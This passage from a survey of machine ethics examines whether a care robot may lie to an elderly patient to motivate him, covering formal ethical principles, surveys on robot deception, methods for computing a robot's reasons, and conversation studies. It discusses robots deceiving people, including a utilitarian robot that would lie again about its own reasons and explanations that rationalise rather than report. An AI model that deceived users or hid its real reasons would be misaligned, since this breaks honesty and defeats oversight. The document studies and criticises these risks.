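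Lindner and Bentzen add a "meritorious principle" to cover Kant's duty to help others. In their example, a man can either rescue a drowning woman or refrain. Refraining uses nobody as a means, so the basic formula allows it. The added principle requires the agent to choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people, so the man must rescue her. In Mr. Smith's home, the same principle requires the robot to lie, unless the modeller gives not lying a goal of its own, such as respecting him.

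Small changes to the model can reverse the basic verdict. If the robot lies to make its manufacturer look good, and his health is only a means to that, the lie is impermissible even though it has the same effects on him. If his daughter overhears the lie and it upsets her, the lie is still permissible under reading 1, because her distress doesn't help make him healthy, but impermissible under reading 2, because the lie affects her and its goal doesn't benefit her.

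Lindner and Bentzen say they were not trying to interpret Kant correctly. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) objects that their approach rests on an informal and subjective notion of how an action affects people. It instead formalises another of Kant's tests, based on whether everyone could act on the same principle without contradiction. In Mr. Smith's case, this test gives the more familiar Kantian answer that the robot may not lie, because if every care robot invented threats to motivate patients, patients would stop believing them and the lie would no longer work. The answer still depends on how the modeller words the principle, since "Lie to patients who will never find out" might pass.

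### Whether a robot can lie at all

Some people would say that a robot can't lie, because it has no beliefs or intentions. Kneer (2020), in *Can a robot lie?*, lists three criteria that philosophers and psychologists often consider central to lying:

1. The statement is false.
2. The speaker believes it is false.
3. The speaker intends to deceive the listener.

Philosophers dispute whether a lie must be false and whether the speaker must intend to deceive. In an earlier study of human speakers, 70% of participants said that a speaker was lying when she made a true statement that she believed was false, intending to deceive. Barefaced lies are a problem for requiring an intention to deceive, because the speaker knows they will fool nobody. Robots can make false statements. Kneer thinks a robot meets the requirement of believing a statement is false if it can represent the statement as false,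 whether or not this counts as belief in a richer sense. A robot can also have a goal and information about how its actions serve that goal, but it is harder to say whether this is enough for an intention.

HERA's model doesn't meet the third criterion, because the robot's listed intentions include the lie and Mr. Smith's health but not the false belief. The modelled act is therefore not a lie by Kneer's criteria. Adding the false belief to the robot's intentions would correct this, but the lie would then also break double effect's condition against intending anything bad. The Kantian verdict would change too if the modeller listed the false belief as a goal, since one of the robot's goals would then harm Mr. Smith. A modeller could reply that the robot intends the false belief only as a means, not as a goal, but HERA's list of intentions doesn't distinguish the two.

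Other definitions classify the case differently. In *Lies and Deception*, Wagner defines a lie as a statement the speaker knows is false, whether or not the speaker intends to deceive. He calls a lie "deceptive" only if it benefits the liar at the listener's expense, and "prosocial" if it benefits the listener at the liar's expense. The junkyard lie benefits the listener, but not at the robot's expense, so it doesn't quite fit either category.

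Robots that run on language models also say false things without any plan to deceive. In the experiment described in *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a participant asked such a robot whether it was the one she passed near an archway, and it answered, "Yes, that's likely me." Such an answer can simply be an error. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a behavioural test to tell errors from deception. A model tells another player what it will do in a game, then makes its move. In one condition the other player has already moved, so the message can't influence that player's choice. A model that sends misleading messages mainly when they can influence the other player is behaving like a deceiver, whatever its internal processes.

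Kneer tested how ordinary people use the word "lie". He recruited 399 people online and analysed the answers of 333. Participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either a human or an advanced robot. Ken thinks that the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. In half of the stories she is in the hotel. In the other half she has just gone out, so Ken's statement is accidentally true.

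| | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| Said he lied, statement false | 92% | 92% |
| Said he lied, statement true | 75% | 64% |

In all four versions, around 80% or more said Ken intended to deceive the guest, and people blamed the robot about as much as the human. Kneer concludes that the everyday concept of lying applies to robots as it does to people.

Participants read in the story what the robot "thinks" and "knows" and that it can make its own decisions, which makes this result more likely. They had to infer the robot's intention but not its belief. The experiment also used a single scenario, and Kneer calls for replications in other contexts and with physical robots. Still, the result suggests that a designer can't expect Mr. Smith to excuse the junkyard story on the grounds that machines don't lie. Kneer is more concerned that people who blame the robot may put too little blame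 on the humans who use it to deceive.

### Which lies people accept

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people about three kinds of deception, following a distinction in *Robot Betrayal* by the philosopher John Danaher. Each participant read one story:

- *A lie about the world.* Maria has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and asks a care robot when her husband will be home. He died three years ago. The robot says he will be home soon.
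- *A hidden ability.* A cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly records video of a guest.
- *A feigned ability.* A robot in a home goods store helps to carry a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow. A worried colleague tells it to stop and finds someone else to help.

| | Mean approval (−100 to +100) | Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the world | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 |
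| Hidden ability | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 |
| Feigned ability | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 |

People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the robot's complaint, but on average approved only of the lie. Approval of a robot's statement therefore depends on more than how deceptive it seems. Opinions about Maria's robot varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59.4 points.

Rosero and colleagues then asked participants how they would justify what the robot had done. In Maria's case, 58% gave one of the two common answers, that the lie spared her feelings or that it prevented harm. The figures were 23.6% for the hidden camera and 27.1% for the feigned soreness. The researchers asked everyone for a justification, and a person can supply one without accepting it. Stine Johansen, a researcher who wrote a commentary on the study, therefore misreads the 58% as the share of people who thought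 the lie was justified. Only 58 of 161 participants called the hidden recording unjustifiable, though Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, reports that most did.

The study used only one story for each kind of deception, so its results can't distinguish the effect of the kind of deception from the effect of the circumstances. Maria's robot lies for her benefit, and in the story, ignoring her or calling her doctor every time wouldn't work. The cleaning robot invades a guest's privacy, and although there were recent robberies in the area, the story doesn't give protection as the reason for the recording. A lie about the world that cheated Maria out of her savings would presumably have scored much lower. Rosero and colleagues recommend follow-up studies with videos, role-play or real encounters, since people may react differently to reading about a robot than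 to being deceived by one.

Mr. Smith's case falls somewhere between these stories. The robot lies for his benefit, as it does for Maria's, but he can understand the truth, and the lie is meant to change what he does, not to spare him pain. The lie also works partly by making him feel sorry for the robot, much as the complaint about soreness worked on the colleague. He may feel this even if he knows that the robot can't suffer, an effect that *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* calls partial deception. People's approval of Maria's robot is therefore weak evidence that they would approve of his.

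### What language models recommend

A designer who doesn't want to settle such cases in advance might let a language model decide when to lie. Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *What Should a Robot Do?*, compared the answers of 82 people with those of six models available in 2023. In two high-risk scenarios, a robot helps an older adult sort pills or teaches a child to swim. In the other two, the robot plays a game with an older adult or a child.

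In the high-risk scenarios, people and models agreed that the robot shouldn't give false information, except in one answer by GPT-3.5. People were more willing than the models to let the robot lose a game on purpose, especially to a frustrated player. For the game with the older adult, 39% of people gave explanations that treated deception as always acceptable, and another 32% said it depended on the situation. Apart from GPT-4, the models generally opposed losing on purpose and insisted on fair play.

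GPT-4 matched the human majority most often. It differed in only two cases, both about whether the robot should lose on purpose after a child makes a bad move. People were almost evenly split on this, with 54% opposed when the child was calm and 52% when the child was frustrated. Rogers and colleagues gave each model each scenario only once, so they couldn't measure how much its answers vary. Newer models have replaced all six, so the results are weak evidence of what a current robot would do.

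*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) reproduced three earlier studies and found that GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's in two of them. In the third, participants judged the same behaviour by a human or a robot, and nearly all the correlations between models and people were low. A model that has learned when people forgive a human nurse's white lie may therefore poorly predict when they would forgive a robot's.

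### The arguments over white lies

In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac argue that robots working closely with people will need to deceive them. They use "deception" for any act meant to misdirect someone or cause a false belief, without implying that it is wrong. People do this constantly for good reasons. For example, they get along better by praising a colleague's haircut or showing interest in a team they don't care about. A robot nurse that expresses sympathy may already be deceptive in this sense, since nobody knows whether robots can have emotions.

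Isaac adds that Asimov's laws sometimes require a lie. If a murderer asks a robot where his intended victim is, the robot can protect the victim better by sending the murderer the wrong way than by staying silent. In Wagner's example, a rescue robot finds a badly injured person who may be better off not hearing the true odds of survival.

According to Bridewell, a robot has to represent what other people believe and want in order to lie well. It also needs standing norms, such as "be truthful", and ulterior motives, which are goals that can override those norms. A robot could choose among such goals using Wagner's framework, which lists the outcomes for both parties under each combination of actions. The robot's disposition determines which outcomes count. An altruistic robot maximises its partner's outcome, while an egoistic robot maximises its own. Both might tell Mr. Smith about the junkyard,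 the altruistic robot for the sake of his health and the egoistic robot to complete its task.

These examples don't support the junkyard lie very well. The murderer has no claim to the truth, and the injured person can do little with it, but Mr. Smith could use it to decide how to live. Complimenting a haircut is also a custom that both people know, whereas Mr. Smith has no reason to expect his robot to invent threats.

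The most common argument against robot lies concerns trust. Johansen notes that people trust robots less after catching them in a lie. HERA's model leaves out this loss of trust because it ends with Mr. Smith in good health. If he has a 30% chance of finding out and k = 1, a utilitarian robot may still lie unless the damage to his trust is greater than 30, or six times the value of his health. That is a lot of damage for one lie, but perhaps not if he also stops believing the robot about his medication.

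The damage can also spread beyond his home. A human carer's fib stays between two people, but a manufacturer may install the same program in thousands of homes. One news report about the junkyard lie could make all of the manufacturer's customers doubt what their robots tell them. The calculation for a single home leaves out this harm.

Defenders can reply that trust depends on which lies a robot tells, and the approval of Maria's robot gives them some support. Bridewell also points out that nobody has to believe a robot, since people weigh what they hear by its source and content. That argument works for a salesperson's claims about a used car, but it doesn't help Maria, who can't remember the facts, or Mr. Smith, who can't easily check what will happen to his robot.

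Manipulation is a separate worry. In Stanford CIS's *These are the ways robots deceive us*, Woodrow Hartzog warns that robots in people's homes will learn in detail what appeals to their owners and which of their biases can be exploited. For him, the key question is whom the robot serves. Isaac answers that a robot that can assess right and wrong and simulate empathy is as safe as a lying human. But in HERA somebody enters the values by hand, and a manufacturer that set a low penalty for false beliefs would get a robot that lied freely.

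A ban on false statements wouldn't prevent manipulation either. If the care company really scrapped robots that failed to motivate their patients, the robot could truthfully say so, and Mr. Smith would feel the same pressure. The principle of double effect would permit the statement because the model would contain no false belief.

The most serious problem for a robot that is supposed to explain its decisions arises when Mr. Smith asks whether the junkyard story was true. If the robot admits that it wasn't, he loses the false belief and the motivation it gave him, and the total falls to −5. If the robot lies again, he stays healthy, and the total is +3 even if the new false belief counts as another −1. The utilitarian principle therefore requires a second lie. A robot that applies this principle to its own explanations will give false ones whenever the truth would undo the benefits of an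 earlier deception.

The robot could keep an accurate record for Mr. Smith's nurse while continuing to deceive him. The nurse could then check its decisions, but Mr. Smith, whom they affect most, could not. Alternatively, its designers could allow it to tell some lies, but never about its own reasons. Mr. Smith could then find out that it was trying to get him to exercise just by asking why it had mentioned the junkyard.

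## Computing the reasons for a judgment

A robot has to work out its reasons for a judgment before it can give them honestly. For a robot that uses HERA, reciting the whole formula that produced the verdict would make for a long explanation. Even for a trolley with one person on each track, the do-no-harm formula refers to eight separate facts, and it gets longer with every consequence in the model. Lindner and Möllney therefore devised a way to pick out the parts of the formula that decided the verdict. Their method uses only the formula and the causal agency model, so nobody has to write explanations by hand.

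### Prime implicants and prime implicates

The method relies on two ideas from logic. Take a formula about three statements, each of which is true or false:

φ = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃)

The symbol ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or", so φ is true exactly when x₁ is true and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is true.

A *prime implicant* is a list of statements joined by "and" that guarantees φ and contains nothing superfluous. φ has two, x₁ ∧ x₂ and x₁ ∧ x₃. The longer list x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ also guarantees φ, but it is not prime because it would still guarantee φ without x₃.

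A *prime implicate* is a list joined by "or" that must be true whenever φ is true, again with nothing superfluous. φ also has two of these, x₁ on its own and x₂ ∨ x₃. φ is true if any prime implicant is true, and false if any prime implicate is false.

### Three kinds of reason

If φ is the formula for an action's permissibility, HERA can give three kinds of reason for judging the action permissible:

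- A *sufficient reason* is a prime implicant that is true in the situation. It guarantees the verdict whatever else is the case.
- A *necessary reason* is a prime implicate, without which the verdict would have been different. HERA shortens it by removing any part that is false in the situation.
- A *necessary part of a sufficient reason* is a necessary reason whose parts all occur in a single sufficient reason.

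Suppose x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false. The only sufficient reason is x₁ ∧ x₂. HERA shortens x₂ ∨ x₃ to x₂, so the necessary reasons are x₁ and x₂, which are both parts of the sufficient reason. If x₃ is also true, HERA does not shorten x₂ ∨ x₃, and x₁ is the only necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient reason.

To explain why an action is impermissible, the program applies the same steps to ¬φ, the negation of the formula.

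The third kind of reason comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who held that what people call a cause is usually an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* (INUS). A lit match and dry straw are together enough to burn down a barn. The match alone isn't enough, and lightning could have burned the barn down without it. Lindner and Möllney loosen this definition so that a reason can also be sufficient by itself. Otherwise the deontological principle, whose formula contains only one fact, would have no reasons of this kind.

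### One person on each track

Lindner and Möllney's main example is a symmetric trolley problem. A trolley is heading for person 1, and a bystander can either pull a lever to send it towards person 2 instead (a₁) or refrain (a₂). The equations d₁ := ¬a₁ and d₂ := a₁ determine who dies. Each death has a value of −1 and each survival +1.

For refraining, the do-no-harm formula is:

(Bad(d₁) → ¬Causes(a₂, d₁)) ∧ (Bad(d₂) → ¬Causes(a₂, d₂)) ∧ (Bad(¬d₁) → ¬Causes(a₂, ¬d₁)) ∧ (Bad(¬d₂) → ¬Causes(a₂, ¬d₂))

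If the bystander refrains, person 1 dies and person 2 survives. An action can't cause something that doesn't happen, so the parts about d₂ and ¬d₁ are true automatically. That leaves person 1's death and person 2's survival. The principle is satisfied if each of these is either not caused by refraining or not bad, which gives four prime implicants:

| Prime implicant | True here? |
|---|---|
| Refraining causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival | yes |
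| Refraining does not cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival is not bad | yes |
| Person 1's death is not bad, and refraining does not cause person 2's survival | no |
| Neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival is bad | no |

(The published definition of "bad" has its inequality reversed, and two of the published prime implicants contain misprints.)

The two prime implicants that are true are the sufficient reasons. One prime implicate is that either refraining does not cause person 1's death or this death is not bad. Since the death is bad, HERA shortens this to "refraining does not cause person 1's death". HERA keeps both parts of the other prime implicate, which concerns person 2's survival, because the survival would have to be both caused and bad to change the verdict. Only the fact about person 1's death is a necessary part of a sufficient reason, so the robot says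 that refraining is permissible because it does not cause the death of person 1.

For pulling the lever, the program starts from the negated formula, which is true if the action causes anything bad. The only sufficient reason is that person 2's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Each of these two facts is also a necessary reason, so the robot can say that pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the death of person 2.

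The explanation for refraining is less informative than it seems. Refraining never causes anything in HERA, so a do-no-harm robot would give the same kind of reason for standing by in every emergency. The necessary reason suggests that the verdict would have been different if refraining had caused the death, but no HERA model can represent that case, and a listener can't tell this from the robot's sentence.

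### When two harms would each be enough

Now suppose that pulling the lever kills both people. Either death is enough to make the action impermissible, so the judgment is overdetermined. The program finds:

| Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|
| Bad(d₁) ∧ Causes(a₁, d₁) | Bad(d₁) ∨ Bad(d₂) |
| Bad(d₂) ∧ Causes(a₁, d₂) | Bad(d₁) ∨ Causes(a₁, d₂) |
| | Bad(d₂) ∨ Causes(a₁, d₁) |
| | Causes(a₁, d₁) ∨ Causes(a₁, d₂) |

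Each sufficient reason mentions only one death, so it can't contain a necessary reason, which always mentions both. The robot therefore has to use one of the other two kinds of reason. The but-for test failed in the same way for the two factories that polluted a lake.

Mackie's own definition would avoid this gap. It requires a part to be necessary only for the condition it belongs to, as the match is for "match and dry straw", not for the whole outcome. "Pulling causes person 1's death" would then qualify as a reason, as would the same fact about person 2. The robot could always give a reason, but giving only one could mislead.

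Suppose the junkyard lie would give Mr. Smith a false belief and would also upset his daughter, who is listening. The do-no-harm principle forbids the lie for either reason alone. If the robot tells his nurse only that the lie would upset the daughter, the nurse may suggest waiting until the daughter has gone home.

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to plans and deals with this problem. In its example, a plan consists of one good action, a₁, and two bad ones, a₂ and a₃. Under the deontological principle, the badness of a₂ and the badness of a₃ are each a sufficient reason to reject the plan. The program then computes a minimal hitting set, which contains at least one fact from every sufficient reason and no unnecessary facts. Here it contains the badness of both actions, so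 the robot can say that the plan is impermissible because a₂ and a₃ are bad, and the user learns that both must be removed.

For the two deaths, this gives four hitting sets with the same facts as the four necessary reasons, but joined by "and" instead of "or". One of them lets the robot say that pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes both deaths. Another would have it say that both deaths are bad, which is true but gives the bystander nothing to change. A designer would therefore have to make the program prefer facts that someone can change. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem with programs that classify people, where a sufficient reason may cite something the person can't change, such as their age.

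### The cost of computing reasons

Lindner and Möllney's program explains very quickly why refraining is permissible, but it needs several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer to explain a verdict under double effect, which is longer than Mr. Smith would wait for an answer. The program is slow because it lists every prime implicant, and there can be exponentially many.

The list can grow quickly under the do-no-harm principle. For a permissible action, each consequence that occurs can satisfy the principle in two ways, by not being caused or by not being bad. With n consequences there are therefore 2ⁿ prime implicants, so 2 consequences give 4 and 20 give more than a million, but there are only n prime implicates, one for each consequence. For an impermissible action, there are n prime implicants and 2ⁿ prime implicates. A robot could therefore save a lot of computation under this principle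 by computing necessary reasons for what it permits and sufficient reasons for what it forbids.

The program could also look for one reason instead of all of them. It would start with all the relevant facts that are true in the situation and go through them one at a time, discarding each fact if the remaining ones still guaranteed the verdict. The facts left at the end would be a sufficient reason. This is fast for do-no-harm, where each check is simple, but the robot might miss a reason that would have been more useful to the listener. Lindner and Möllney planned to use faster algorithms, including ones that exploit the simple structure of principles like do-no-harm.

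### Which reasons help people

Lindner and Möllney expected sufficient reasons to show the general pattern behind a judgment and necessary reasons to show what would have had to be different. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* suggests that necessary reasons, where they exist, fit human preferences better because they are shorter and usually fewer. Overdetermined judgments are an exception, since the two deaths produce four necessary reasons and only two sufficient ones.

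Whatever kind of reason the robot gives, the listener may not know the principle behind it. Someone who hears that pulling the lever causes a death might ask why that determines the judgment, when refraining also leads to a death. Lindner and Möllney leave this question open. Krarup and colleagues tested whether people can work out the principle for themselves.

One study recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245. Each participant read a robot's judgment of the usual trolley problem and a reason based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Half of the six versions were contrastive, meaning they also included the robot's judgment of the alternative. Participants then predicted what the same robot would conclude about pushing the man in the footbridge case.

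People who had read a utilitarian reason were more likely to expect the robot to permit the push than people who had read either of the other two. The most convincing comparison is between the non-contrastive deontological and utilitarian versions. Both gave the verdict that pulling the lever was permissible, and only the reason differed. Participants still made different predictions about the push, so they must have used the reason and not just the verdict.

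They also had to assume that the deontological robot would consider pushing a man inherently bad, because it had said only that pulling a lever is not. Principles with several conditions, such as double effect, would be much harder to infer from one example, and Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may have to state them explicitly.

Contrastive explanations tended to have a larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant, possibly because people work out the contrast themselves. This is harder under the do-no-harm principle, where it is less obvious that the robot permits refraining.

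Other studies compare causal explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe what would have led to a different result and so resemble necessary reasons. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people recruited through personal contacts ranked both kinds for six scenes in a smart home, and their preferences depended on the context. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports mixed results from earlier research. In one study, by Wang and Yin, counterfactual explanations helped people predict an AI system's decisions but did not reliably make them more confident. A robot that chose the explanations people liked most might therefore not choose the most helpful ones.

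None of these studies directly compares HERA's three kinds of reason, but there is better evidence that people want some kind of moral reason. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* describes three experiments with 3,596 participants in total. When a robot violated one norm to uphold another, justifications that cited the norms and values it had upheld reduced disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations of why it had acted.

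*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) studies commands that a robot should refuse and also could not carry out. The nine commands ranged from pushing an empty cup onto a woman called Gabbie to throwing hot coffee at her. If the robot mentions only its weak arms, people may conclude that it would have obeyed with stronger ones, but they may overestimate its abilities if it gives only the moral reason. Participants' choices suggest that the robot should always give the moral reason and add the practical one only in some cases.

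### Reasons as weighted arguments

HERA computes reasons on the assumption that the robot knows the facts. Baum, Hermanns and Speith took a different approach in *From Machine Ethics to Machine Explainability and Back* (2018), and their longer paper, *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019), develops it for a robot that has to decide under uncertainty. The robot decides by weighing arguments, then keeps those arguments as its explanation.

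Their example is a hospital robot that receives requests from three patients. It can answer a request or recharge its battery, but it doesn't know whether a patient wants a glass of water or needs resuscitation. It decides in three steps:

1. For each possible case and each principle that applies to it, the robot constructs an argument, such as "if this is a resuscitation, I must answer".
2. It multiplies the probability of the case by the importance of the principle to get the argument's strength, and adds up the strengths of all the arguments for each option.
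3. It adds the option's expected utility for the robot's ordinary task and chooses the option with the highest total.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the patient needs resuscitation and a 0.7 chance that the patient wants water. The robot's battery is too low to fetch water and return to the charger. The principle of answering urgent requests has an importance of 10, and the principle of recharging first has an importance of 3. The expected utilities are 1 for answering and 1.5 for charging. The total is 0.3 × 10 + 1 = 4 for answering and 0.7 × 3 + 1.5 = 3.6 for charging, so the robot answers. If the patient only wanted water, the robot can still explain that it answered because there was a real chance of an emergency.

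If the chance of an emergency were 0.2 and the utilities stayed the same, the totals would be 3 and 3.9, and the robot would recharge. Baum and colleagues accept that their method can't guarantee that the robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is some hope. They consider the result justifiable in many settings, but would want firmer guarantees for something like an autonomous weapon.

The stored arguments also cover the final choice, whereas the justifications in GRACE cover only which types of action are permitted. But the expected utility enters as a single number, so when the choice depends on it, the robot can't say much about why. The set of arguments can also become very large, since ten unknown yes-or-no facts produce up to 1,024 cases, each with an argument for every principle that applies. Baum and colleagues leave open how to extract a useful explanation from these arguments,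 a problem that HERA's sufficient and necessary reasons address. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) also uses arguments, to make explicit the knowledge implicit in an agent that relies on machine learning.

### HEXAR and explanations from several components

The answers to many questions about a robot's behavior have nothing to do with morality. If Mr. Smith asks why the robot didn't come when he called, the reason may be that it was respecting his wish to be alone, or that it was plugged into its charger. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) presents an architecture that gives each part of a robot its own explainer and uses a selector to choose which one should answer.

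The system was tested on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a studio apartment. The robot had five modules, each with a different kind of explainer. For example, a language model read the navigation logs, a causal model produced counterfactual explanations of failed attempts to get human help, and a fixed template reported when the robot had run out of time to finish speaking. If a module had failed or the plan was invalid, the selector chose the corresponding explainer automatically. Otherwise, a language model chose one based on the question.

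The researchers created 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the robot's path, so they knew the true cause of each. Each situation had three versions of the task, with three questions per version, so every method had to give 180 explanations. One alternative gave all the logs to a single language model, and the other ran all five explainers and had a language model combine their answers.

| | HEXAR | Single language model | All explainers combined |
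|---|---|---|---|
| Named the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included something false | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. Running all the explainers usually found the cause too, but often added errors. For example, when the robot couldn't move because it was charging, the combined answer correctly included that cause but also a nonexistent mistake in the plan. This is a good argument for giving fewer reasons when explaining a moral decision, as long as the robot doesn't leave out one that matters.

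Three of the researchers rated the explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and they disagreed on only about 1% of the ratings. All the methods used the same fairly small language model, with 14 billion parameters, and a larger one might handle the full logs better. The study covers one robot in one apartment, and Love and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

HEXAR has no moral module, but HERA's method could serve as one more explainer, because the architecture accepts any technique. The selector would then need a different rule, because the current one always selects a module that has failed. If a robot refused to throw hot coffee at someone and its arm had also failed, it would mention only the arm and leave out the moral reason, which Hanson and colleagues found people want to hear.

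### Faithful to the formula, the world and the robot

HERA derives its reasons from the same formula and model that produced the verdict, so they are guaranteed to be faithful to the formula. A robot could still introduce errors when putting those reasons into words, for example if it used a language model, as HEXAR does to turn some of its counterfactual explanations into natural sentences.

A reason can accurately reflect the robot's formula and still be wrong about the world. In the case of the overloaded boat, a do-no-harm robot would say that the crew may throw the man into the sea because this does not cause his death. That explanation would correctly report the program's reasoning, but hardly anyone would accept it.

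Krarup and colleagues use a simpler test. A plan causes a harm if one of its actions has that harm as an effect and the harm is still present when the plan ends. If their model listed the man's death as an effect of throwing him overboard, their robot would call the plan impermissible because it causes his death. The two robots would give opposite explanations of the same death, even though each explanation would be faithful to that robot's own formula.

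A reason can also be true without being what moved the robot to act. Lindner and Möllney illustrate a related problem with the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of someone visiting a friend in hospital. The do-no-harm principle explains why the visit is allowed, but not why anyone would make it, so "Because visiting you does no harm" is a poor reason to give the friend, even if it is true. The friend wants to hear that the visitor cares about them.

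Double effect comes a little closer, because it requires the agent to intend something good. A robot that sat with Mr. Smith after his fall could cite his comfort as the intended good, because a person had entered it in the model. But if the robot was there because of its schedule, or because a learned controller had earned rewards for staying near people, the explanation would describe the model rather than the robot's actual reason for being there. Baum and colleagues see a similar risk when a learned component makes the decision and a program reconstructs the arguments afterwards, since those arguments may be a rationalisation.

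Engineers can test for this much as they can with a language model, by changing the fact the robot cites and running it again. They have to check whether the robot's action changes, not only whether HERA's verdict does. If the robot still sits with Mr. Smith after they set the value of his comfort to zero, his comfort was probably not the reason it stayed.

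## Discussing a moral judgment with people

After a robot reaches a moral verdict, it has to explain the verdict and its reasons to someone who may disagree. Immanuel does this with prepared sentences. HERA's model checker returns a verdict and a record of which conditions of the ethical principle the action met and which it violated. The software uses both to choose a sentence pattern and a sequence of movements from a database. For example, if Immanuel judges the junkyard lie by the principle of double effect, it says that lying is not allowed because it would use a bad means.

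The prepared patterns keep what the robot says close to what the checker found, but they also limit what it can discuss. If Mr. Smith objected that he had seen through the lie from the start, Immanuel would need a pattern for that objection and a new causal agency model without the false belief.

### The head and its hidden operator

Immanuel's head comes from InMoov, an open-source robot design that people can 3D-print. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots Across Various Moral Dilemmas* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018) describes how it moves. The head and eyes turn up, down, left and right, and the jaw opens and closes. The speech program outputs the timing of each sound in a sentence, so the software can move the jaw in time with the words. Designers can combine these movements into nods, head shakes and glances.

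Wächter and Lindner also describe the architecture meant to let Immanuel hold such conversations by itself. One component translates a situation into a causal agency model, and others apply the ethical principles and compute reasons. The last component determines what the robot says and how it says it, including its movements.

The group's experiments did not use this autonomous mode. The 2018 study was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe is autonomous. The experimenter sat some distance behind the participant and started recorded sentences and movements from a control screen. To support the illusion, participants were told to speak clearly so the robot could understand them, and the experimenter "woke" Immanuel by wishing it good morning. Participants learned only afterwards that a person had operated the robot.

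An earlier study from 2017 was probably run the same way, since Wächter and Lindner say they leave the autonomous mode off in their empirical experiments. The results of these studies are therefore about how people respond to a robot that seems to reason about morality, and are not evidence that HERA can follow a conversation.

### Conversations about lying

In the 2017 study, Lindner and colleagues had people discuss with Immanuel whether lying was permissible in a given situation. The robot followed a fixed plan:

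1. It expressed doubt about whether the lie was right or wrong.
2. It disagreed with the participant's view.
3. It asked the participant to justify that view.

A robot with several ethical theories is well suited to this plan because it can usually find one that supports the other side. It can cite the utilitarian principle to someone who rejects the junkyard lie and double effect to someone who accepts it. But a robot that always disagrees is not reporting its own verdict. If Mr. Smith's nurse thought it was, she would be mistaken about what the robot was likely to do. The robot could avoid this by saying that it was arguing the opposite case.

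Participants who tended towards utilitarian judgments were at first more certain of their view than those who tended towards deontological ones, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the conversation. The robot's objections may have made the utilitarians less sure, or the others may have become more confident while defending their view. People might also change in this way after talking a case through with anyone, or after thinking about it alone for ten minutes. Separating these explanations would require a comparison group that discussed the lie without being contradicted.

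Lindner and colleagues also found both defenders and opponents of the lie among people of each tendency. A robot that classified Mr. Smith as a utilitarian from his answers to trolley problems could therefore easily be wrong about whether he would accept being lied to. They concluded that social robots need a more fine-grained representation of moral reasons.

The 2018 study, which used a slightly changed version of the same dilemma, gives a good idea of what those reasons are. Thirty participants produced 22 different arguments about the lie, including these:

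| Argument | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| The lie is useful | 9 |
| The man alone is responsible for his health | 7 |
| It is a white lie, so it is acceptable | 6 |
| The lie betrays his trust in the robot | 5 |
| The robot should find another way to motivate him | 5 |
| Lying is bad in itself | 4 |
| Sincerity is an important good | 2 |

A few people also worried about long-term effects on the man or on society. HERA's model of the case leaves out the man's trust, any alternative to lying, and his responsibility for his own health, which was the second most common argument. Immanuel could therefore have computed a correct reason under one of its principles without answering what many participants said.

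### Which decisions people blamed

Wächter and Lindner recruited 30 German-speaking students aged 19 to 32. Because Immanuel is only a head, it could hardly claim to have gone shopping or looked after a child. It therefore told participants about its "colleagues", robots of the same model with arms and legs, and asked for their opinion of what each had done. There were four stories:

- *Lying.* A care robot can tell Mr. Smith the junkyard lie or not.
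- *Childcare.* A robot can let a ten-year-old watch a film that is rated for children over twelve and that the child's parent has forbidden.
- *Shopping.* A cashier gives a robot ten euros too much, and will have to pay for the mistake himself. The robot, which always donates its owner's change to an orphanage, can return the money or donate it too.
- *Mine.* A robot can redirect a runaway train, which will kill one miner and save four.

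After each story, Immanuel asked what its colleague should do and only then revealed what the colleague had done. It asked whether this was morally wrong, and why. Participants then rated on a questionnaire how much blame the colleague deserved. Each person heard two stories in which the robot took the action in question and two in which it didn't. The median ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

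| Dilemma | Blame for this action | Blame for the alternative | Preferred by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, or don't lie | 35 | 10 | 16 / 14 |
| Allow the film, or forbid it | 80 | 0 | 2 / 28 |
| Donate the extra money, or return it | 70 | 0 | 3 / 27 |
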